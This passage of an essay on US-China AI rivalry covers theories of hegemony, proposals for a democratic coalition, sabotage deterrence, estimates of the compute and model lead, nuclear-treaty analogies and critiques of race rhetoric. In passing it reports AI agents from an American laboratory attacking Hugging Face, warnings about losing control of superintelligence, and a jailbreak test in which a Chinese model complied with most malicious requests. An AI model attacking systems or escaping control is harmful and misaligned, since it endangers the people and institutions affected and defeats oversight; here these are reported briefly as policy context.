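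Robert Gilpin, a realist, was less hopeful in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He thought a dominant state made rules that mainly served its own interests, and that other states went along because it was powerful and because some of them benefited too. He argued that such an order does not last because it becomes more expensive to run while the leader's technology spreads to its rivals. A rising state eventually demands new rules, and this has often led to a major war. Kindleberger's theory suggests that a country leading in AI might test models for everyone and help other countries contain an escaped system, while Gilpin's suggests that the tests would favour the leader's own companies.

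Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can survive the decline of the state that built them. American economic dominance shrank in the 1970s, but governments kept most of the trade and monetary institutions, because they were useful and keeping them was easier than building new ones. So even a short lead in AI could have lasting effects if the leader used it to build institutions that other countries wanted to keep. Snidal added in 1985 that a small group of states could fill the role of a single leader, so a coalition might also be able to lead on AI.

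### American dominance

The Trump administration wants the United States alone to lead. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The plan recommends selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications so that they don't buy Chinese ones, and closing gaps in chip export controls. It also recommends that a federal centre test advanced models for national security threats, but most of the plan is about building faster.

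Officials have since treated the lead itself as a form of safety. President Trump said in September 2026 that winning would help address the risks of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Republic World's *Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence* reports that at the UN General Assembly he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. By November he was open to "reasonable" rules that did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

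In June, Bessent said that the biggest AI risk for America was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Explaining in November how a lead would protect people, he claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Better models can help defenders find weaknesses first. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI, so Bessent was wrong about where attacks come from, and staying at the frontier helped produce that attack.

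In June, Sacks estimated the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes his conclusion that "every month counts". On this view, the government should never give up any of the lead to be more cautious, which removes one of the main benefits that advocates of technical leadership promise.

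The administration has not been consistent about chips either. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, urged senators to resist pressure to sell Nvidia's H200 or similar chips to China. His testimony, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), called access to chips and the tools for making them the most important factor the United States could control. Within days, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that some licensed sales have gone ahead while wider restrictions remain. Supporters of the sales hope to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but each chip also helps those companies catch up.

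### A coalition of democracies

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that democracies lead together. They would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. Members would also use compatible safety tests, defend each other against AI attacks, and share the economic benefits. For example, they could align their rules for approving medicines so that drugs discovered with AI reached patients in every member country sooner.

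To join, a country would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States. These include a way for courts or other overseers to stop autonomous weapons, a ban on using such weapons against the country's own people, and an end to buying citizens' data for mass surveillance. Amodei says American law still permits those purchases, so the United States, the coalition's most powerful member, would have to change its laws to qualify.

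The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, and he wants the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out to grow steadily. Independent assessors in member countries would test the most powerful models for four dangers, and governments could block a model that failed. The dangers are cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

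The plan can work only if China believes that it could join one day. Chhabra's testimony gives it reason to doubt this, because he compares relaxing chip controls to admitting China to the World Trade Organization, which he regards as a strategic mistake. Yet that organisation, which grew out of a 1947 trade agreement among 23 governments under American leadership, is a leading example of a small club that drew in the rest of the world. If its supporters now think admitting China was foolish, Beijing has little reason to expect a better welcome in an AI club.

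### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think no country could turn a lead into lasting control of AI, because its rivals would stop it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage the AI project of any rival that seemed close to dominating them through superintelligence. They might begin with spying, go on to cyberattacks that spoil the training of the model, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. No government in this situation tries to dominate the others, because each knows its project would be sabotaged.

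Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore oppose a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence. They recommend making the threat of sabotage more stable, for example by telling rivals what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities. They also want to keep advanced chips from terrorists and rogue states, and they want more chips made in the United States because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply. A technical lead still helps in this plan, but mainly by protecting a country from domination.

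Sabotage can deter a government only if its rivals can see what it is doing and stop it. Spies can spot a new data centre more easily than a better algorithm running in an old one, and a developer can spread its work over many sites. A cyberattack might delay the project by only a few weeks. Leaders may also be unwilling to attack a nuclear power.

Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, but Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a bid for dominance to provoke it. If they are right, China would be most tempted to attack when the coalition's plan was close to success.

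### How large the lead is

The United States has far more AI computing power than China, though estimates of the gap vary. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a national ratio of only five to one. The figures may differ partly because the first compares leading laboratories and the second compares whole countries.

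The gap in chip production is wider still. Chhabra told senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies probably made around a hundred times as many of them. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese hardware is improving, however. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Huawei has built its own network for linking chips, though it carries less than half as much data as Nvidia's.

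The lead in the models themselves is much smaller. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours put the gap at six and a half months.

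Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. Chinese companies make many of the leading open models, so China's lag in 2026 may be closer to four months than seven. If an American company adds safeguards to prevent misuse of a new ability, a comparable model without them may be on the internet four months later.

These estimates are based on model release dates. According to ChinaTalk, this understates the American lead by about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

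Another problem is that a government considering a slowdown needs to know how long China will take to reach America's present level, which nobody can measure. Nearly all the published figures instead measure how long ago American models reached China's present level. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

### Is the lead long enough to spend on safety?

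The Institute for Progress estimates that 16 times as much compute should give a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese laboratories make up half of that lead by distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. That leaves six and a half months, close to the measured gap.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much caution would shorten the American lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings of compute, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. Suppose a law made American laboratories move half their compute from building more capable models to safety work. Their compute advantage would fall from 16 times to eight. If distillation still helped China as much as before, their lead would shrink from six and a half months to a little over three.

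Delaying releases might reduce the American lead even less. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months of testing, Chinese laboratories would wait six months longer for models to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap would probably stay the same and might widen. This depends on companies keeping their secrets during the delay, since Chinese laboratories also learn from published research and possibly from spies.

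Six months is long enough to test a model thoroughly but much too short for Congress to pass a law, which Amodei says can take several years. Scientists may also need far longer than six months to learn how to control superintelligence. Anthropic hopes the lead in 2028 will be roughly two to four times as long as it is now.

A national lead also does not protect a company that slows down alone, because its American competitors are closer behind it than Chinese companies are. OpenAI can use the American lead for safety only if Anthropic, Google and xAI have to slow down too. That would require an agreement among the companies or a law, and the officials who talk most about the lead are the least willing to pass one.

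### The Baruch Plan

The United States once had a much clearer lead in a dangerous technology and tried to turn it into international rules. In early 1946 it was the only country with atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. The committee thought inspectors could not reliably police plants that remained under national control.

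Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He added swift punishment for any country that broke the rules and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment.

The Soviet Union objected strongly to the order of events. The authority would begin by surveying uranium deposits, taking over dangerous plants and sending in inspectors. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its remaining secrets only when these controls were working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had its bombs.

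Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and work out controls separately. This would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto at the UN, where the United States could usually count on a majority. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach at the end of December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan was never adopted.

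Stalin also had reason to refuse because he expected to catch up. In August 1945 he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and his spies had already obtained secrets from the American project. Some historians think he would have rejected any offer. If so, a fairer order of events would not have saved the plan.

The United States also tried to control the scarce input, uranium, which it and Britain had been buying up since 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union found uranium in Central Asia and Eastern Europe and tested a bomb in August 1949. By then Congress had also stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets with Britain, its partner in the wartime project, and Britain went on to build its own bomb.

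Modern chips are harder to replace than uranium. Making the most advanced ones at scale requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and export restrictions keep those machines out of China. But China is months behind in AI, while the Soviet Union was years behind with the bomb. China therefore has even less reason than the Soviet Union had to accept a deal that opens its laboratories before the United States gives up its advantage.

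### Does seeking a lead make the race worse?

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) argues that American chip controls have made AI more dangerous. Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China down, so it spends more on its own chips and restricts exports of minerals that Western industry needs. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. The article also says that no safety regime can work without China, and that the controls rule out Chinese participation. It cites Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race with China could create a "perfect storm" for safety disasters.

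Anthropic replies that a close race is the most dangerous kind, and that export controls slow the follower without making the leader hurry more. The company also points out that China was investing heavily in its chip industry years before the United States imposed broad controls in October 2022.

The Cairo Review was too pessimistic about diplomacy, because the two governments agreed to open talks on AI in 2026 while the controls were still in force. Its warning about Taiwan is harder to dismiss, since the danger would increase as the controls succeeded. Advocates of a lead have not shown that the United States could extend its lead from six months to two years without a crisis.

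### Why would the leader restrain itself?

A long lead reduces the pressure on a government to race, but also its need to bargain. Trump claims the United States is ahead "by a lot" and has cited this as a reason to protect the lead, with little interest in using it to slow down or negotiate. Companies are also tempted to protect a lead, because a model is worth most while nobody else can match it.

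Leaders have several reasons to hold back. One is that they don't want their own AI to escape. Another comes from *After Victory* (2001), in which the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that weaker states had less reason to fear and resist the United States after 1945 because it accepted limits on its power in the institutions it built. A country that expects to lose its lead has a further motive, since rules it writes now may protect it later.

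These reasons have had little effect on American policy so far. Amodei's coalition depends on them, because nobody outside could make the United States obey the coalition's rules. The fate of his proposal for binding tests at home would therefore be an early sign of whether the coalition could work. If Washington won't bind its own companies, its allies can hardly expect it to follow common rules when those rules become burdensome.

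### How a lead leaks away

Gilpin expected technology to spread from the leader to its rivals, and in AI this happens within months. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, describes three ways China gets round the export controls: finding more computing power, industrial espionage and distillation. Chinese companies obtain computing power by making their own chips, smuggling American ones, and using data centres abroad. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which is legal because the export rules cover the sale of chips but not their use over the internet.

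ChinaTalk says one distillation campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges with an American model. American companies have responded by hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures have reduced the useful data by 90 to 99 per cent. But customers who use a model to write software still see the code and each action the model takes, so rivals can keep learning from it in the field where copying has probably helped them most. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that distillation helps a lot with some abilities and much less with others, and that most of it is benign.

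Advocates reply that imperfect controls still slow competitors. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) finds that export controls have substantially slowed China, even though officials often acted too late. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that copying mainly helps a laboratory catch up, and that overtaking the leader requires better ideas of its own. The United States can therefore keep a lead of some months, but a two-year lead by 2028 would be a sharp break from the experience of four years of broad controls.

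### What do outsiders owe to the rules?

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan (2026) welcomes Amodei's proposal for binding tests but thinks the coalition is too narrow for the dangers Amodei describes. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government had joined. Ryan says inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, and people who have to obey rules should help write them. Poor countries, which often have weak hospitals and computer defences, appear in Amodei's plan mainly as recipients of benefits. Ryan wants the United Nations to begin work on verification now, and wants a body broader than any coalition to have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems.

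Supporters of the coalition can answer that somebody has to start, and that a universal body would need the consent of the governments it was meant to restrain. Ryan's own model, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968, was unequal, since it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and asked all others to go without. Nearly every state joined anyway, because most gained from it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

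Outsiders can also weaken the coalition's own policy. Chips in Southeast Asian data centres are already helping Chinese companies, and Washington would find it hard to stop this without help from the host governments. Those governments can ask for something in return, so the coalition may have to give them a say in its rules even if it rejects Ryan's argument about legitimacy.

### Democratic values do not control a machine

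A democratic government can lead the world in AI and still lose control of it. The Hugging Face attack began in a US laboratory. Wang wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, and his warning applies equally to American and Chinese systems.

Anthropic answers that American laboratories take more care. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. A US government centre found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This is good evidence that American companies do more to prevent misuse, but little evidence that they do more to prevent loss of control.

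A technology does not automatically spread the values of the people who built it. Drexel gives the example of the internet, which American engineers designed to resist central control and which China turned into a tool of censorship and surveillance. He argues that the United States has no clear idea of what democratic AI should be, so winning the AI race would not be enough to spread it.

### If a repressive government led

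The best argument for seeking a lead is that rules written by a dictatorship could be much worse and might never end. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who can refuse to obey. In Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces let a huge crowd march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Anthropic warns that AI could end this dependence. Machines could read every message and pick out dissidents, and armed drones would fire on command. China already uses simpler systems against Uighurs and sells surveillance technology to other governments. If the Chinese Communist Party had the world's best AI, it could strengthen dictatorships everywhere.

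Democracies write bad rules too, but voters can remove the people who wrote them. Someone unsure which country would govern AI better therefore has a reason to prefer the one whose mistakes are easier to correct.

Amodei recognises that this difference is not guaranteed. He warns that an elected government with an obedient army of drones could also entrench itself, so a democracy would need the safeguards before it had the drones. The argument is also stronger against Chinese dominance than for American dominance, because China would be equally unable to impose its rules if both countries held back or if neither could get far ahead.

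The fear of a Chinese lead also does not justify avoiding safety rules in the United States. Chinese laboratories have much less computing power and rely partly on copying, so the United States could probably slow down somewhat and stay ahead while its chip controls held. The danger of a repressive state taking the lead is a good reason to keep those controls, but a much weaker reason to release American models without testing them.

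## How moral language can justify whoever leads

A government that cared about democracy and one that only wanted to win could give the same speech about why democracies should lead in AI. E. H. Carr, a British diplomat turned historian, thought this was a general problem with moral argument between states. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), he tried to explain why powerful countries so often conclude that morality is on their side.

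### Carr and Morgenthau on the morals of the powerful

Carr attacked the belief that what is good for the leading country is good for the world, which he called the harmony of interests. In the nineteenth century Britain promoted free trade, which suited it because its factories could undersell almost everyone else's. British economists had good arguments that free trade would make all countries richer, but a German manufacturer who could not yet compete with Manchester had reason to fear that under free trade he never would. The German economist Friedrich List complained in 1841 that Britain had climbed to the top with the help of tariffs and was now kicking away the ladder.

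Carr thought the British and French used peace in the same way after the First World War. They had most of what they wanted, so they could condemn anyone who tried to change the international order as an enemy of peace. Privileged groups use such doctrines "in perfect sincerity", he wrote, because people easily come to believe what suits them. If he was right, we cannot judge whether a moral claim is self-serving by whether the speaker believes it.

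In *Politics Among Nations* (1948 and later editions), Morgenthau warned governments against equating their own aims with the moral law. He believed the moral law applied to states, but no government could be certain what that law required in a particular dispute. A government that thought its cause was God's would also become reckless, because it would regard concessions as betrayal, whereas two governments that admitted to pursuing their interests could at least reach a compromise.

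A moral argument for somebody's leadership usually goes through four steps:

1. The speaker names a value that nearly everyone shares, such as safety, freedom or development.
2. The speaker presents one country or company as the guardian of that value.
3. The guardian's advantage becomes a condition of the value, so that weakening the guardian endangers everybody.
4. Anyone who objects to the advantage appears to oppose the value.

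The third step needs the most scrutiny. A town needs a fire brigade and may have an excellent one, but that doesn't mean the fire chief should own the water supply. The step is sometimes justified, because police weaker than the local robbers couldn't protect anyone. Dividing the argument into four steps shows where to ask for evidence.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best historical example because its text explicitly treats members unequally. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check its civilian nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI committed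 all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to help prevent nuclear war. It made the five nuclear powers guardians of that goal while letting them keep weapons it denied to others. Countries that objected could easily appear to favour proliferation. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory. After India tested five weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior Indian politician, accused the nuclear powers of "nuclear apartheid". His complaint was accurate, and it also helped India defend its tests.

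Members still dispute whether the nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain. The nuclear powers point out that the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, and that Article VI sets no deadline. Their critics reply that all five are modernising their arsenals and that China's is growing. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In 1995, members made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, so the states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse. A year later, the International Court of Justice supported the critics when it advised that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as hold them. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

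Carr would have recognised this pattern, yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably also made the world safer. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. American security guarantees to countries such as Germany and Japan also helped limit the spread, so the treaty's effect is uncertain. But a country without nuclear weapons gains a great deal if its neighbours also go without them, even under an unfair rule.

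An AI treaty could easily repeat the bargain. The United States and China could agree that nobody else may train models above a certain size, and promise to discuss limits on their own models later. Brazil might be safer under this rule, but the promise would be worth little without a date and a penalty.

### America as the guardian of freedom

In the American version, the value is freedom. In June 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" in the AI contest, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Morgenthau warned against equating a nation with the moral law in this way. It makes bargaining harder, because a politician who has told voters that China is a supervillain will struggle to defend a fair compromise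 with it.

Companies have taken the third step further than politicians have. The Wire China recounts that OpenAI asked the US government to let it train models on copyrighted material and warned that otherwise "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". By that reasoning, writers who want to be paid for their books are obstacles to democratic AI. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay that opposed safety regulation.

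Domestic critics can then seem to be helping the enemy. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, relays OpenAI's report that people in China used its models for influence operations about American data centres. The report may well be true, since governments do run such operations. But OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a stake in the debate. And agreement from somebody in China doesn't affect whether a resident is right to worry that a new data centre will raise her electricity bill.

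The charge of hypocrisy fits some Americans better than others. President Trump talks mainly about winning, so he makes fewer claims about democracy that anyone could call hypocritical. Amodei talks about democracy much more, but the coalition he proposes would at least bind its own members.

### China as the guardian of a shared future

Chinese officials appeal to equality and development. Xi Jinping often describes his aim for the world as a "community with a shared future for humanity", and his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 applied the idea to AI. It said all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and it opposed exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to cut off supplies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan that called for "global solidarity" and common technical standards. China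 also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai.

China's argument follows the same four steps. It starts from the principle that everyone should share in the benefits of AI, and presents China as the country that will make this happen. Chen (2026) reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that China's representative at the UN dialogue in Geneva called the country an "advocate, promoter and pioneer" of helping others build AI capacity. China then treats an end to American chip controls and a larger role for an organisation based in China as requirements of equal development. When Amodei proposed slowing down only as far as the American lead allowed, China's Foreign Ministry accused such critics of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

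Some of this criticism of the United States is fair. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing advantages, which is also List's complaint about the ladder. China has also made powerful models freely available, and a hospital in Kenya that downloads one benefits whatever Beijing's motive was. According to The Wire China, China's benefits from this policy include influence, goodwill, and projects worldwide that build on Chinese technology.

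The 2023 initiative stresses respect for each country's sovereignty, and a government can cite this principle when foreigners object to its use of AI against its own citizens. A shared future among governments can therefore exclude people whose own government mistreats them, as China's surveillance of Uighurs shows.

### Companies as the guardians of safety

Critics of company ethics call the same thing "ethics washing", which means using ethical principles to improve a reputation or avoid regulation. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger helped popularise the phrase in 2019 after serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had many industry members. He had worked on a list of "red lines", including a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but the final guidelines used the term "critical concerns" instead.

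"Popewashing" is the religious variety, in which a company borrows the moral authority of the Vatican. Microsoft and IBM were among the first signatories of the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 declaration sponsored by the Pontifical Academy for Life. It commits signatories to principles such as transparency and inclusion but has no means of enforcing them. The charge of popewashing applies when a company uses its association with the Church, such as a photograph with a cardinal, in place of doing what the Church asks. It is not a criticism of the Pope's encyclical, whose demands on AI companies go further than the Rome Call's.

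Anthropic attracts the most suspicion because it talks the most about danger. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the timing. On 1 June 2026, a week after investors had valued it at $965 billion, the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Three days later it warned that AI might soon improve itself, and called on leading laboratories to find a way to slow or pause together. On 9 June it released a new model. Evidence that models were dangerously capable was also evidence that Anthropic made very capable models, which appeals to investors. Sam Altman had already accused the company of "fear-based marketing".

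A Chinese state university has its own reasons to doubt an American company that wants to keep China behind, but American critics make similar points. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks all three parts of his September plan would help Anthropic. The company already does much of the testing it wants the law to require of others. Its proposed agreement among laboratories would let the industry regulate itself, even though the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, could enforce existing law more aggressively.

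Amodei has reasons for his condition that American companies keep their lead over China, but the condition closely fits the third step. It also means the plan would never require Anthropic to fall behind a Chinese rival. Neither point shows whether the plan would reduce the danger without unreasonably burdening everyone else.

### A morally binding accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026), the accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump called it morally binding. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

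"Morally binding" can mean that somebody will feel guilty or lose respect if they break a promise, and people keep many promises for those reasons. But companies usually write contracts when a promise matters to them, and none of the six would lend another a billion dollars without one. Calling an unenforceable promise morally binding also makes it harder for legislators to ask for a law, because they would seem to doubt the signatories' honour.

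The leaders benefit most here. They decide what counts as adequate control and can tell Congress that they have already acted. But smaller companies avoid the expense of a new law, and the government gets outside audits sooner than a law could provide them.

The accord might also have more legal force than its text suggests. American law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and the FTC has long punished firms for breaking promises in their own privacy policies. If a signatory advertised its compliance but secretly ignored the accord, the FTC could perhaps treat that as deception. The commission would have to be willing to bring the case, and the promise would have to be specific enough to prove that the company had broken it.

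### Who gains from calling it a race

The moral case for American leadership depends on the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence, or at least AGI. If China isn't racing, an American slowdown is much less dangerous. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has studied this claim for longer than most. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), he and Cave warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners even before a race existed. By 2025 he considered the strong version of the claim a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his conclusion that the actual race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

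He and three co-authors then traced who promoted the story and what they gained. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of the co-authors, presents much of their evidence. It begins in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he said that restricting facial recognition would make America fall behind China. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House panel that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In 2022 Scale won a $249 million contract from the Defense Department. The department's requested AI budget rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

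This method can show that people who spoke of a race made money from it, but not that they did so for the money or that the contracts would have gone elsewhere if they had kept quiet. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake, and soon started a fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. He may have been seeking profit or investing according to his beliefs. Transformer also discloses that its main funder supported two of the research institutes that shaped the Biden administration's policy on China, so the magazine is not a complete outsider.

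The beneficiaries also don't all want the same thing. In September 2025 Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips needed controls but wanted American technology to spread abroad, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Each position suited the speaker's business. Politicians also use China to justify laws that have little to do with it. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, said in Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) that the competition was real but that people used it to "unlock" other policies, such as stopping states from passing their own AI laws.

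In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for such arguments in six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. She went through about 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses and grouped passages by theme. Three beliefs recurred: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American AI serves American values. Senators repeated all three. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would strengthen the Communist Party's values and asked how to promote AI that strengthened open societies. One witness, the head of a deepfake-detection company, warned against copying China's "state-driven" regulation.

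Her examples show that senators and executives used the same language, but they do not show who learned it from whom. She gives examples of each theme without counting how often it came up. She says participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, yet her list places only eight of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings solely in that category. The industry also did not always oppose regulation. At the first hearing, Altman proposed that the government license the most capable models.

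He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, offer an explanation that relies less on greed. They reviewed the academic and policy literature and found that the Cold War comparison comes largely from officials and commentators who treat AI as a national security issue because it has military as well as civilian uses. Officials whose job is to look for threats tend to find them. As Rendall and colleagues point out, groups with inside information and an interest in competition have exaggerated foreign threats before.

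### Is China racing?

Chinese policy gives some support to the sceptics. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that China's leaders have not made AGI a national goal. They found no sign of a large state project like the one that built the atomic bomb. A 2024 party resolution on economic reform treats technology as a means to development, and the government's "AI+" programme promotes AI use in ordinary businesses.

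Spending also suggests that China is not racing the United States for the lead in AI. The four biggest American builders of data centres planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned about $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. But Brookings attributes part of the difference to export controls and a shortage of capital, so China may still be trying to lead despite spending less.

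Xi has also urged China to compete. In 2018 he told officials to occupy the "high ground" in critical AI technologies, as Abiri notes, and he has called on the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are trying to build AGI. But Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told Congress in April 2026 that policymakers and the industry as a whole were more interested in "several different AI races", including one to make models more efficient. Lohn (2026), testifying to a congressional commission the same month, also thought China appeared to be in a different race from the United States.

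The evidence suggests that China is competing hard for economic and technological leadership, but it gives little support to the claim that its government is racing to build superintelligence. This conclusion could be wrong if China has a secret project. Even without one, China could reach dangerous capabilities soon after the United States does, because its laboratories are only months behind. Americans can reasonably prepare for that without claiming that the Chinese government is already trying to beat them to superintelligence.

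False talk of a race could also start one. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is racing for permanent dominance, they will have reason to start racing themselves. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks the word "race" is already changing how officials, companies and the public in both countries see the relationship.

### Does talk of rivalry turn the public against cooperation?

The effect on the public is harder to find than Xiao suggests. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2018 survey of Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, included an experiment. Some people read that America needed to stay ahead of China in AI, some read about the dangers of an arms race, some read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read none of these. Everyone then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it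 should work with China to avoid an arms race.

The message about staying ahead made little difference to either answer. The warning about an arms race reduced support for more military investment by 27 per cent. Attacks on China may therefore do less to reduce support for cooperation than critics fear. But the experiment tested a single short message about competition, not years of politicians calling China a villain. It also took place before most people had used a chatbot, and opinion may have hardened since 2018.

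Later polls find that Americans do care about leading. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* asked people to rate its importance to the national interest from 0 to 10, and most gave high ratings. When the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, only 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll that found more support for safeguards than for leading China in technology. A campaign for artists' rights paid for that poll, so the exact ranking deserves caution. Still, the results are compatible, because people can want their country to lead and also want its companies to act responsibly. Politicians who invoke the race to reject safety rules are therefore claiming more public support than they have.

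### A self-serving claim can be true

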